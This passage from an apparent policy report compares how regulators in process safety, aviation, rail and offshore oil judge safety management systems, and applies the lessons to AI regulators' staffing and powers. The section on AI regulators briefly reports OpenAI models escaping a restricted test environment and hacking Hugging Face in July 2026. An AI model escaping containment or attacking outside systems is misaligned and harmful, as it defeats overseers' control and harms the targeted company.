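On this scale, the neglected SMS of the helicopter operator in the Calabasas crash was present but not fully operating. An SMS mandate can bring every firm to the first step quite quickly. Inspectors need time to judge the fourth step, because they have to see what happened to hazards after people reported them.

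### One change followed through a plant

Suppose a refinery raises the flow through a unit from 50,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by installing a larger pump. A relief system that could safely vent the old flow may be too small for the new one, and a vessel could then burst in an upset it would previously have survived. OSHA begins its published list for refineries with this kind of change. The inspector follows the management-of-change record from the request to the equipment.

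| Stage | Failures that the paper can reveal | Failures that need a field check or an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The form gives no technical reason, or the approval is dated after the pump went in | The pump is a different model from the one on the form |
| Hazard review | There is no relief calculation, or it uses the old flow | The relief valve is smaller than the calculation assumes |
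| Procedures and training | The procedure still has the old limits, or the night shift is missing from the training list | Operators attended the training but can't state the new limits |
| Startup | The safety review is dated after the restart | The reviewer ticked off an alarm that does not work |
| Field check after startup | The updated piping diagram leaves out the new pump | The crew has added a bypass that appears in no document |

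An inspector can check much of the middle column by comparing dates. Even without special knowledge of pumps, they can see whether the approval, training, safety review and restart happened in that order. The right-hand column takes more expertise and time to check, and it contains the failures that matter most on the day of an accident.

The worst case is a change with no record, because the inspector has nothing to follow. OSHA found refineries that had changed an alarm setting, installed a bypass around a control valve or put up a shed near a hydrocracker without any review. To catch such changes, the inspector has to look at the plant first and then check the records. For the pump, the inspector would compare the unit's current flow with its original design and ask process engineers and lead operators what has changed. The 2007 program also had inspectors request three years of work orders,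 which they could search for jobs with no matching change record.

An inspector could make all of these checks and still miss a calculation based on the wrong emergency, for example a blocked outlet when a fire would produce more vapour. The form, the calculation and the installed valve might all agree. Only an engineer who reworked the problem would notice the error, and an inspector with a list of questions and a few days on site will rarely do that.

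### Four kinds of evidence

Inspectors in all three regimes rely on documents, traces of use, observed practice and technical condition. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in what they can prove.

Inspectors examine documents such as the policy, procedures, hazard analysis and diagrams. These show what the firm intends, but a consultant can write most of them without anyone at the plant working differently. A missing document is more informative. Many of the citations for operating procedures at refineries were for having no written procedure, which is hard to excuse at such a site.

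Traces of use are the records staff produce as they work, such as work orders, test readings, training lists and closed recommendations. In companies' own files, OSHA found repair orders marked "fix today" that had waited a week or longer. It also found pipes whose recorded thickness had increased between measurements, and nobody had asked why. Steel pipe doesn't grow thicker in service, so at least one of the readings was probably wrong, and the firm could not know how much metal was left.

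Inspectors observe practice by watching people work and asking them questions. This can reveal a procedure that operators ignore because it is impossible to follow. But staff may behave differently in front of an inspector, or keep quiet about a problem that could embarrass their manager. Papadakis and Porter recommend planned visits, so that the right people are available, but also want authorities to be able to make surprise visits.

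Technical condition is the state of the equipment, such as the thickness of a pipe, the size of a relief valve, or whether an alarm sounds. It is the best evidence of present danger and the hardest to fake. It is weaker evidence about management, since a new plant may be in excellent condition under managers who will let it decay. It can also be hard to observe. Corrosion under insulation, which inspectors found repeatedly at refineries, can be advanced before it is visible from the outside.

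Inspectors often learn the most from a conflict between a plant's records and the condition of its equipment. Any plant can have a dead gas detector. But if the detector has clearly been dead for months and last week's test record shows it working, someone signed for a test that did not happen, and the inspector has reason to doubt every other signature in the file.

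## Filing, acceptance and approval of the documents

Inspectors usually visit a plant or an airline after it has started operating. OSHA may not have seen the firm's safety documents by then, but Britain's offshore regulator must accept a platform's documents before the platform produces any oil.

### Keeping and filing

OSHA's process safety management (PSM) standard does not require employers to submit their documents. The employer writes and keeps them, and shows them to an inspector on request. A lack of contact from OSHA has no legal meaning, and a site that has never heard from the agency may have an excellent hazard analysis or none at all. If the system is deficient, the employer is responsible and cannot claim that an official approved it.

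The Environmental Protection Agency also requires the firm to file a Risk Management Plan describing its hazards, accident history and prevention program, and to update it at least every five years. The agency can audit the plan and demand changes, but the firm doesn't need the agency's approval to operate. The agency's receipt of the plan shows only that the firm has filed it, and the firm remains responsible for preventing releases. But filing does create a dated statement that the firm can't quietly rewrite after an accident. Laws that make AI developers publish their safety frameworks have the same advantage.

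### Declarations by charter operators

Existing charter and air tour operators must submit a declaration of compliance to the FAA by 28 May 2027. NATA's *Member Update* (2024), from the trade association for charter companies, stresses that this declaration comes at the end of the work of setting up an SMS. An operator that signs it is stating that its SMS is already built and in use.

The FAA does not have to accept the declaration. It plans to assess compliance during routine surveillance, and operators must produce evidence on request. The accountable executive remains ultimately responsible for safety, whether or not anyone has checked compliance.

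Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an agency about something material, but this deters a dishonest operator only if someone is likely to check. Suppose a real SMS would cost $50,000 and the FAA uncovers one false declaration in ten. An operator that cared only about money would sign falsely unless getting caught cost it more than $500,000. Honest mistakes are even harder to deter, because Part 5 requires an SMS "appropriate to the size, scope, and complexity" of the organization, and an operator that sincerely believes a thin system is appropriate has probably not lied.

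The FAA had proposed that new operators also submit a statement of compliance, but it decided instead to assess their systems along with everything else it checks before certifying them. A new charter company should therefore have had its SMS assessed before its first paying flight, while an established competitor only has to sign a statement of compliance. The FAA makes this slightly unclear in its explanation of the rule, where it says that pending applicants have 36 months to comply. The section of the regulation on those applicants does not include that period.

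Several aviation associations and an air ambulance service, LifeFlight of Maine, asked the FAA to phase in the charter requirement. They complained that operators could not consult the agency before it judged their systems, so a firm could break the rule through misunderstanding. Phasing in the requirement would also have given inspectors time to learn how to oversee an SMS. The FAA refused, but it extended the deadline from 24 to 36 months and said that operators could contact it for help. The extra year is useful to operators that understand the rule, but one that has misread it might spend the added time building the wrong system.

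### Why the FAA dropped acceptance of airline revisions

When the 2024 rule added new requirements, large airlines already had safety management systems that the FAA had found acceptable. The agency first proposed that these airlines submit their changes for acceptance within 12 months. The final rule required them to make the changes by 28 May 2025 but dropped the requirement to submit them.

The FAA reasoned that airlines must already show on request that their systems comply, and that its inspectors could check the changes with their existing methods. In its summary of the changes, the FAA adds that not requiring a separate acceptance for existing airlines treats them the same as charter operators and new airline applicants.

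This is sensible administration, but it makes the word "accepted" less informative. Existing airlines did not have to obtain acceptance for the parts the 2024 rule added, such as the code of ethics. What FAA acceptance shows about an airline's SMS therefore depends on which version the agency accepted.

### Approval of a manufacturer's plan

Manufacturers must get approval for a plan to build a safety management system (SMS). Existing manufacturers had to submit their plans by 28 November 2024 and have until 28 May 2027 to put the system in place. A company applying for a production certificate submits its plan during the certification process and has 36 months from submission to implement the SMS.

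The plan describes the new or existing policies and procedures the company will use to meet each requirement. The company bases the plan on a description of its organization, which can be a summary. The FAA wanted this description because a type certificate comes with no organizational requirements, and a company might otherwise apply its SMS to the factory and leave out the design office.

Some commenters asked whether a company needed a finished SMS to get a production certificate. The FAA answered that Part 5 requires only that the company submit its SMS plan first. The agency does not say that it must also approve the plan before issuing the certificate. A new manufacturer can therefore lawfully build aircraft for up to three years before finishing its SMS.

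The FAA says it gives new manufacturers this time for consistency, because existing manufacturers get the same time to develop their systems while they continue production. A practical argument for the delay is that a company can't show its SMS works before it has made anything, because much of the system monitors production and aircraft in service. The certificate also depends on other requirements, including a document on how the company assigns responsibility for quality, but during those three years it isn't evidence that the company's SMS works.

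The FAA had also proposed starting the period when it approved the plan and allowing one year, but the final rule allows 36 months from submission. A slow review therefore can't postpone the company's deadline, which is good for the public. However, the rule sets no deadline for the FAA's decision, so a company could spend months building a system from a plan that the agency then rejects.

Two manufacturers' associations wanted some applicants to have a year after certification to submit the plan. The FAA refused, partly because writing the plan "need not be complex". That simplicity is also a good reason not to read much into the plan's approval. The manufacturer has a separate duty to implement and maintain an SMS that meets the rule, so it is responsible if the finished system proves deficient.

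### Examination of Seveso safety reports

The Seveso III Directive requires the operator of a new upper-tier site, the most hazardous category, to send the authority a safety report a "reasonable period" before construction or operation begins. The authority must examine the report and tell the operator its conclusions before the site starts up, and do so again after each update. Where appropriate, it must prohibit the site from operating. Lower-tier sites send no safety report, and they send in their prevention policy only if national law requires it, so an outsider can't assume that any official has read that policy.

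The European Union does not describe the authority's conclusions as an approval. The article on safety reports does not treat the authority's silence as consent, but it also does not expressly forbid an operator to start if the authority is late. A member state can be stricter. An authority that never replies has failed in its duty, and the operator's responsibilities continue whatever the authority concludes.

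The report must also name the organizations involved in writing it. This is useful to outsiders because a report written mostly by consultants is weaker evidence that the firm's own managers understand the hazards.

### Acceptance before operation

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* are the British rules for oil and gas platforms and drilling rigs. A platform's operator must send the authority a safety case at least six months before starting production, and may not start until the authority has accepted it. A drilling rig's owner must send one at least three months before moving the rig into place.

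The operator of a new platform must wait if it hears nothing from the regulator, whereas a well operator normally gives 21 days' notice of drilling and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. The platform operator must also review the whole safety case at least every five years and send in a summary. According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025), the regulator issues no letter on the outcome, and an operator that hears nothing has nothing more to do. An outsider can't tell from the lack of a reply how carefully anyone read the review.

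The safety case has to show that the operator's management system is adequate to ensure compliance with the law, that its audit arrangements are adequate, and that it has identified the major hazards and controlled their risks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which handles offshore oil and gas jointly with a government minister, has published the standards it applies. Its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, lists elements that are almost essential to a description of the management system, including accountability, safety culture, workload, control of change and the use of lessons from incidents. An assessor who applies this list is judging the firm's account of how it is run, which is about as close as anyone can get to assessing competence from documents.

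HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for inspectors on an earlier version of the rules, states that acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". The operator must "demonstrate" that its arrangements are adequate, which HSE takes to mean "show" rather than "prove". HSE tells inspectors to use professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny. Because acceptance involves no verification, HSE regards an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious contravention.

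Acceptance therefore depends on the operator's honesty, much as a charter operator's declaration does. Acceptance also provides an expert's judgement that the system would be adequate if the description were true. Once its case is accepted, the operator must follow the procedures in it and remains responsible if the system is deficient.

### Frozen systems and shared ownership

Having to get approval for changes can discourage a firm from improving its system. Under the British regulations, an operator must normally submit a revised safety case three months before making a material change, and the revision has no effect until the authority accepts it. OEUK, the offshore industry's trade association, publishes guidance on which changes count as material. Under the earlier rules, HSE aimed to finish its assessment within the three months but was not legally required to.

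The regulations allow urgent action. An operator can make minor revisions without acceptance. An operator prosecuted for departing from its safety case has a defence if following the case would have been bad for safety and there was no time to revise it. When an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must reduce that risk and notify the authority within 24 hours. The wait for acceptance mostly affects planned improvements. Three months is tolerable on a platform designed to stand for decades, but it would be a serious obstacle for an organization that changes its methods every few weeks.

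Approval does not make the regulator a co-owner of the system in law, though there is some truth to the idea in practice. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator may return a weak safety case, or raise numbered issues that the operator must resolve before acceptance. An operator can also withdraw its submission, normally after talking to its inspector. This exchange should improve the safety case, but it also means that the regulator's staff have helped to shape it, so an official who later finds it inadequate has to criticize colleagues' work. It is hard to say how often this affects a decision.

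Repeated correction also makes acceptance less informative about the firm, much as coaching does with inspections. In the earlier invented example, passing an inspection raised the probability of competence from 50 to 69 per cent. If safety cases had the same pass rates at the first attempt, but all the competent firms and 85 per cent of the weak ones passed after several rounds, acceptance would raise it only to 54 per cent. The corrections may well make the installations safer, but an outsider would learn more about the operator from the issues the regulator had to raise than from the acceptance.

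Britain gives early advice on platform designs without approving them. In 2005 it replaced the design safety case with a simpler, earlier notification, which HSE considered but did not formally accept. Under the 2015 regulations the authority must reply with comments or state that it has none, so operators hear about problems while the design is still cheap to change. The American commenters wanted roughly this from the FAA, and a similar exchange over a draft SMS would have served charter operators better than an extra year.

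### When the public learns something

The routes differ in when an official must first reach a view on the firm's documents, and in what that view covers.

| Route | When an official must first judge the documents | What the judgement covers |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA Process Safety Management | No fixed date | The parts an inspector selects |
| EPA Risk Management Plan | No fixed date | The filed plan, if the agency audits it |
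| FAA declaration by an existing charter operator | No fixed date | The parts the FAA examines in routine surveillance |
| FAA approval of a manufacturer's plan | After submission, with no deadline | The system the company intends to build |
| Seveso safety report for a new upper-tier site | Before the site starts up | The system and technical measures as the operator describes them |
| UK offshore safety case | Before operation | The operator's case for safety, including its management system |

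Acceptance before operation gives the public the earliest reliable evidence of competence, because an operator may not start without it. A Seveso report can provide evidence almost as early if the authority responds on time. In both cases the evidence is modest until an inspector has compared the system described on paper with the site. A charter operator's declaration gives the public almost no evidence until the FAA tests it, which could happen in 2027 or some years later. Once an organization has operated for several years, a recent and thorough inspection is better evidence than any of these documents, including an accepted safety case.

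## The expertise and staff a regulator needs

Auditors and inspectors' unions often accept that an outsider can learn something about a firm from its safety management system, but only once a capable regulator has tested the system.

This view explains some results that the other two have trouble explaining. Government reviewers found the gaps in the American meat plants' hazard analyses, while Exxon's auditors missed the gap at Longford, so the quality of the examiner mattered more than whether a system existed. A capable regulator can also change how firms behave, because a manager who expects an expert to question night-shift workers has a reason to do more than adapt a template.

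If this is right, the number of good inspectors limits how much good evidence there is about firms. Canada's record on this is unusually well documented. It has required railways to have an SMS since 2001 and airlines since 2005, and the Auditor General, who audits government departments for Parliament, has examined how Transport Canada oversees both.

### Canada's aviation inspectors

Canada's aviation authority was the first in the world to require safety management systems, and it expected the rules to change its inspectors' work. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Air Transportation Safety* (2008) gives aircraft tyres as an example. An inspector would once have checked whether the tyres had enough air. Under the new approach, the inspector would check whether the airline had a system for keeping them inflated, and follow up if necessary.

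Transport Canada had 890 aviation inspectors and engineers, who already needed qualifications such as a pilot's licence and now also had to learn to assess an organization. The department had not worked out how many of them it would need or with what skills, and staff numbers had fallen by 8 per cent in five years. About 15 per cent had not finished their initial training in subjects such as risk management and enforcement, and another 15 per cent had missed refresher courses. Trainers had told inspectors that the department was moving from technical specialists to systems auditors and analysts. In 2007 the department had to explain that it would still need the specialists.

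The department moved resources away from traditional audits and inspections to free people for SMS work, but did not measure how much less often it carried out those checks. Inspectors have objected to the shift ever since. In *A Transport Canada inspector demystifies issues and updates us*, published by the inspectors' union, UCTE, airworthiness inspector Karen Houlahan calls SMS a good concept but says it "should not replace a compliance surveillance program". The union fears that airlines will send in reports and leave inspectors to decide whether to challenge them.

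The Auditor General, who unlike a union has no stake in inspectors' jobs, confirmed the shift of resources. The department replied that it had developed a standard for how much oversight to carry out during the transition. It also maintained that an SMS would find potential problems more thoroughly, and that department staff could still inspect aircraft directly if necessary.

That reply undervalues direct inspection as a test of the system itself. If an inspector finds a flat tyre on an aircraft whose airline has an approved tyre-checking procedure, the inspector learns something about the procedure that no review of the manual would reveal. A regulator that cuts inspections to pay for system audits deprives its auditors of some of the evidence they need.

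### Lac-Mégantic and the railway audits

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 July 2013, a freight train began to roll from Nantes, Quebec, where the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway had left it unattended. It travelled about seven miles and reached 65 miles an hour. Sixty-three tank cars of crude oil derailed in the centre of the town of Lac-Mégantic and spilled about 6 million litres. The fires and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

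Transport Canada had already found recurring problems at the railway. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-05*, the railway had a weak safety culture and had implemented its safety management system poorly, so it did not analyse and correct the underlying causes. Audits of the system should have revealed this, but Transport Canada left long gaps between them, limited their scope and did not follow up on the findings, so it never learned how weak the system was. The recurring problems were themselves a strong hint, because a railway that corrects causes should not keep having the same problems.

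Later in 2013, the Auditor General reported significant weaknesses in the oversight of railways' safety management systems. In August 2014, the safety board recommended (R14-05) that the department audit those systems thoroughly and often enough to confirm that they work and that railways fix the problems auditors find.

Transport Canada says it averaged 4 system audits a year at the time of the 2013 report and 25 a year by 2021. Auditing 75 railways once would take almost 19 years at the earlier rate and three years at the later one.

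The invented pass rates used earlier can illustrate how much an outsider could learn from this. Suppose that half of the railways are competent, and that 90 per cent of competent railways and 40 per cent of weak ones would pass an audit. If the regulator audits four of the 75 railways a year, knowing that a railway has not failed an audit in the past year raises the probability that it is competent from 50 to 51 per cent. If the regulator audits 25 a year, the probability rises to 55 per cent. But if the audit is so easy that every competent railway and 95 per cent of weak ones would pass, the probability rises only to 51 per cent, even if the regulator audits every railway every year.

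Canada's audits seem to have been closer to the easy kind. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's 2021 *Independent Auditor's Report*, a follow-up to its 2013 findings, counted 149 staff overseeing 75 railways. They completed 40,530 inspections and 19 system audits in the 2019–20 fiscal year. The audits checked whether a railway complied with the regulations, but not whether its safety management system made it safer, although reports over 14 years had urged Transport Canada to find out. The department had used its standard checklist in only 6 of the 24 audits that the Auditor General examined. It also ignored audit results when deciding what to inspect, even after one audit found a railway with no procedures or records to show that its employees had the required skills.

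These figures weaken the union's objection for railways. Inspectors carried out more than 40,000 inspections a year, so system audits had not replaced direct inspection. The compliance audits also went beyond paperwork, because auditors interviewed staff to confirm that they knew they could report hazards.

In January 2021 the Railway Association of Canada, which represents the railways, told the Transportation Safety Board of Canada that audits were "generally confirming" that railways' processes were effective. Transport Canada had just finished checking only whether the processes complied with the rules and were in use. The association had treated compliance as evidence of safety, much as the oil industry had trusted Esso's system before Longford.

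In March 2022, the department completed its first two audits of effectiveness, which looked at trains on two national railways that had gone past the point they were permitted to reach. The auditors found that staff lacked adequate direction for investigating such events, and that the companies were not evaluating whether their own procedures worked. All of the largest railways had already had at least one comprehensive audit by the end of 2019. These findings are probably the best Canadian evidence for the third view, because a harder test found serious weaknesses in systems the regulator had already audited.

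Since April 2022 all the department's railway system audits have included a test of effectiveness, but R14-05 remains open. In March 2026 the safety board downgraded the department's response to "Unsatisfactory". The department was still developing its new inspection tools and had given few details of how or when it would change the regulations. The board's investigators were still finding railways whose systems did not work well.

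The railway association disputes the value of these audits. It complained in February 2026 that they focus too much on administrative issues, and it attributes a 16 per cent fall in the freight accident rate since 2015 to C$35.5 billion of investment, along with outreach and safety culture. The complaint about administrative issues fits the Auditor General's findings. But the accident rate is a poor guide to the risk of another Lac-Mégantic, because most Canadian rail accidents happen at low speed in train yards.

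The third view is hard to test because, whenever a firm with an SMS has a disaster, supporters of the view can say that the regulator was not capable enough, just as supporters of mandates can say that the firm's system was not effective enough. Testing it would require rating regulators before accidents happen and then checking whether a pass from a highly rated one predicts fewer accidents. Canada's effectiveness audits could eventually supply some of the data, but major accidents are too rare among 75 railways to give a quick answer.

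### Coverage in the other regimes

European authorities inspect their most hazardous sites far more often than OSHA does. The European Commission reports that in 2019–2022 authorities inspected an average of 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous four years. Over the same period the share of lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years rose from 65 to 86 per cent. Several governments blamed the pandemic for less frequent visits. The directive lets an authority visit less often if it has systematically appraised a site's hazards, so the lower figure for upper-tier sites is not necessarily a breach.

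Staff shortages do affect other parts of the European system. In 2022, authorities had gone more than three years without testing 21 per cent of the emergency plans for the areas around upper-tier sites. They mostly blamed the pandemic, but also a lack of staff and money.

OSHA made 559 process safety inspections between January 2017 and January 2020, or about 186 a year. Coglianese and Lazer counted more than 25,000 covered facilities in 2003, so at that rate OSHA would need well over a century to visit each one once. The actual interval may be shorter, because the count is old and some states run their own inspectorates. Even so, most American plants will probably go decades without a planned visit.

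| Regulator | Organizations or sites | Checks a year | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport Canada, railway system audits | 75 | About 25 | 3 years |
| Seveso authorities, upper-tier sites | About 4,750 | At least 3,100 | A year or less for 65 per cent |
| OSHA, process safety inspections | More than 25,000 | About 186 | More than 130 years |

The table shows how much less an outsider can infer about a plant when OSHA has said nothing about it than when a European authority has said nothing. It doesn't rank the regulators, because their checks differ in depth.

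The FAA is about to add a large number of small firms to its inspectors' workload. Canada introduced safety management systems at its first 74 airlines and maintenance companies in four phases, reviewing each part of a company's system as it was built. Even so, most of its regional teams said they needed more direction. The FAA chose a single deadline for charter and air tour operators, so its inspectors will have to start judging all their systems after May 2027, alongside their other surveillance.

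### The skills the work requires

To test a safety management system well, a regulator needs staff who understand the hazard itself and would notice, for example, that a relief valve calculation assumes the wrong emergency. Auditors without this knowledge tend to limit themselves to what they can check, which may be why Canadian railways hear so much from auditors about administration.

Auditing is a separate skill. It includes choosing a sample, tracing one change from the request to the installed equipment, and returning to check whether the firm fixed the problems the last audit found. The regulator of the railway in the Lac-Mégantic disaster failed most clearly at this follow-up.

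Auditors also have to interview people. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada noted in 2008 that aviation inspectors needed training in interviewing. A mechanic will almost certainly say yes when asked whether staff report hazards, but asking what happened after the last hazard the mechanic reported may reveal that nobody ever replied.

Judging management is probably the hardest skill to teach. It includes recognising patterns such as Esso's repeated postponement of one hazard study. Few people are good at all four skills, so a regulator needs teams that combine them. Transport Canada, for example, adds inspectors with operational expertise to its railway audits.

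### What AI regulators have

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the clearest example of a regulator with legal powers over frontier AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

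The AI safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office has about 40 people. Stan gives 36. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 of the office's staff of at least 140. In *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, Politis counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and expects about 40 more posts in 2027.

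This is a small team, but it has few companies to watch. Canada's regulator has two railway staff for each railway. If there are ten frontier developers, the safety unit has four people for each. Suppose a thorough audit of one developer takes six people eight weeks. Auditing all ten once would then use a little over a quarter of the unit's working year. But a developer can change its models and methods several times in a year. Auditing all ten every quarter would take more time than the whole unit has, and the unit also has other work to do.

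Some have proposed a larger team for the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

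A shortage of skills may limit the office more than a shortage of staff. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds help them check whether a developer can protect its models from theft, but are less useful for judging whether its managers respond to bad news. The European Commission describes the office's wider staff as technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, and mentions no safety auditors. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times finding that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

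More staff would not help a regulator that lacks the legal authority to act. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Uuk recounts that it was unclear whether the office could act, because the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A chemical regulator under a similar exemption would be unable to examine a pilot plant.

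Britain built a larger technical body than the EU's AI Office, and did so sooner. Its AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than twice the office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer, and at least two of the office's staff moved to the institute in 2025. According to Voss, the institute had over 150 people early that year, all working on advanced AI. But it was set up to study and test models and had no AI law to enforce, so a developer could decline to show it how the company is run.

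The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much weaker. Its director left in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). By November the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Even if the centre's tests are excellent, the public can't learn much about a developer from unpublished results. A House committee has advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill might give the centre some stability.

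### Outside auditors as a substitute

A law could make developers hire outside auditors to do what the regulator can't. This would bring in more money and perhaps better salaries, but not immediately more experts. According to Lawfare, the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own unit. The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who could help with the technical questions, but auditing a company's management is a different job.

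Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. In the invented example, if leniency raised the share of weak firms that pass from 40 to 70 per cent, the probability that a passing firm is competent would fall from 69 to 56 per cent.

A regulator can counter this by re-examining some audits. Suppose a developer is worth $2 million in future fees to its auditor, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Leniency is then worth $1 million to the auditor. If a lenient auditor who gets caught loses a licence worth $10 million, the regulator has to catch more than one lenient audit in ten to deter leniency. If its reviewers recognise only half of the lenient audits they look at, they have to re-examine more than a fifth of all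 audits.

The regulator could more simply appoint the auditor and bill the developer. The developer could not then switch auditors after a harsh report, though individual auditors might still hope to work for the developer later. The regulator would also need enough experts of its own to choose good auditors and recognise a bad report, so outside auditing can extend the work of a capable regulator but is a poor replacement for one.

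## Worker participation and protected reporting

A refinery's operators and mechanics have some of the knowledge that a regulator struggles to find in the people it hires. They know which alarm everyone ignores and which procedure takes so long that the night shift skips half of it. An inspector who talks to them without a manager present can compare their account with the firm's records. But workers will correct the records only if they know what is in them and expect to keep their jobs.

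In 2012 a pipe thinned by sulphur compounds in hot oil ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The resulting fire endangered 19 workers, and about 15,000 residents sought medical attention. According to a legislative analysis in CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), the US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that workers had raised concerns about this kind of corrosion and that managers had largely ignored them. Some of the workers had written industry papers on the subject. In 2011 a state regulator's investigator at one of the Richmond plants recorded employees' complaint that "operators get ignored" and noted that they had told their supervisors about corrosion.

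### Four rights

Laws on worker participation combine four distinct rights. Suppose the wall of a pipe is getting thinner. A right to know lets workers read the thickness measurements, and a right to be consulted lets them tell the hazard analysis team that the pipe has already leaked twice. A right to report safely protects them if they take the problem to senior managers or the regulator. A right to stop work lets them shut the unit down when the pipe starts to leak again.

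| Regime | Know | Be consulted | Report safely | Stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA Process Safety Management | Hazard analyses and all other information the standard requires | On hazard analyses and the other elements | Not in the standard | Not in the standard |
| Seveso III | Training, but no general access to documents | Involvement in the SMS and consultation on internal emergency plans | Not in the directive | Not in the directive |
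| FAA Part 5 | Hazards relevant to the employee's duties | Employees can propose safety improvements | Confidential system without reprisal | Not in Part 5 |
| California refinery rule | All information developed under the rule, including trade secrets | In every element, throughout all phases | Anonymous reports, with a written reply within 30 days | Refusal of dangerous tasks, and shutdown by the operator in charge |

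The PSM standard requires employers to consult workers, but the eCFR text does not require them to change their plans in response. The standard also contains no reporting channel. A separate federal law forbids employers from punishing workers who complain to OSHA, but it gives workers only 30 days to file a retaliation claim.

Aviation puts the most weight on reporting. When Congress ordered an SMS for manufacturers after the 737 MAX crashes, it required a code of ethics and a confidential reporting system that employees can use without fear of reprisal. The reporting system is much better evidence about a firm than the code, because it leaves a record of reports and responses.

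### California's refinery rule

After the Richmond fire, California wrote its own version of PSM for refineries, which took effect on 1 October 2017. Employees and their representatives take part in hazard analyses, incident investigations, reviews of changes and pre-startup safety reviews. They also take part in studies that PSM lacks, such as reviews of corrosion and other damage and assessments of how staffing changes affect safety. A union can choose which employees participate. At a refinery without a union, the employer must consult its staff to set up a selection procedure.

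In California, any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm and may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit may order one. Washington State seems to give workers more authority. BlueGreen Alliance's *Washington Department of Labor and Industries Issues Long Overdue Protections* describes a refinery rule, in effect since December 2024, that lets all employees and contractors shut down an operation that could cause serious harm. California's limit has a practical justification, since abruptly shutting down a refinery unit can itself be dangerous and the operator in charge is best placed to do it safely.

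The California rule has survived a challenge that the Western States Petroleum Association, which represents refiners, brought in state and federal court in 2019. In a 2024 settlement, state agencies agreed to propose amendments, which they published in November 2025. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026) sets the old and new texts side by side. Under the new text, an employer would provide "effective participation" if it gave advance notice of an activity and considered what participants said. The employer's written plan, not the union, would determine how participants are selected.

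Lawmakers tried to protect the 2017 wording by writing it into statute with SB 966. The state Senate passed the bill 30 to 9 in May 2026, but it stalled in the Assembly on 31 August. On 18 September the state's Standards Board unanimously rejected the amendments, according to *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in the labour newspaper People's World. Gruenberg overstates the change by writing that the amendments would have barred workers from safety reviews, because workers would still have taken part on weaker terms. The 2017 rule therefore stands, but the petroleum association kept the option of reviving its lawsuits if the agencies did not adopt the changes.

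The value of worker participation as evidence depends partly on who chooses the representatives. A manager who picks the hazard team can leave out the operator who keeps complaining about corrosion, and the file will still show that an operator attended. A union can also choose badly, for example by favoring loyal members over those who know the unit, but its choice is independent of the managers whose work the team is judging.

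### The federal provisions of 2024

In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency added similar rights to its Risk Management Plan scheme. It required firms to consult employees about how to act on recommendations from hazard analyses, audits and incident investigations. It also gave workers authority to stop work and a way to report uncorrected hazards anonymously.

In February 2026, EPA proposed to undo most of the 2024 provisions in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*. The proposal would keep an annual notice telling employees that a participation plan is available, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Haynes Boone's *EPA proposes rollback of chemical accident prevention rules* says the proposal would rescind stop-work authority, whereas Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) mentions only a limit on the paperwork for it. Firms must comply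 with the 2024 provisions by May 2027 unless EPA finalizes the repeal first.

The agency wants to avoid duplication and bring its scheme back into line with PSM. The argument is reasonable for hazard reports to the government, because workers can already complain to OSHA. It is weak for stop-work authority, which PSM does not contain.

### Whether participation makes plants safer

There is little direct evidence that these rights prevent major accidents. In 2019 the Chemical Safety Board reviewed four catastrophic incidents, including the Richmond fire, and judged worker participation inadequate at all four sites. The review shows that federal participation rules had not secured adequate participation there, but like the European figure on management failures, it leaves out sites that had no accident.

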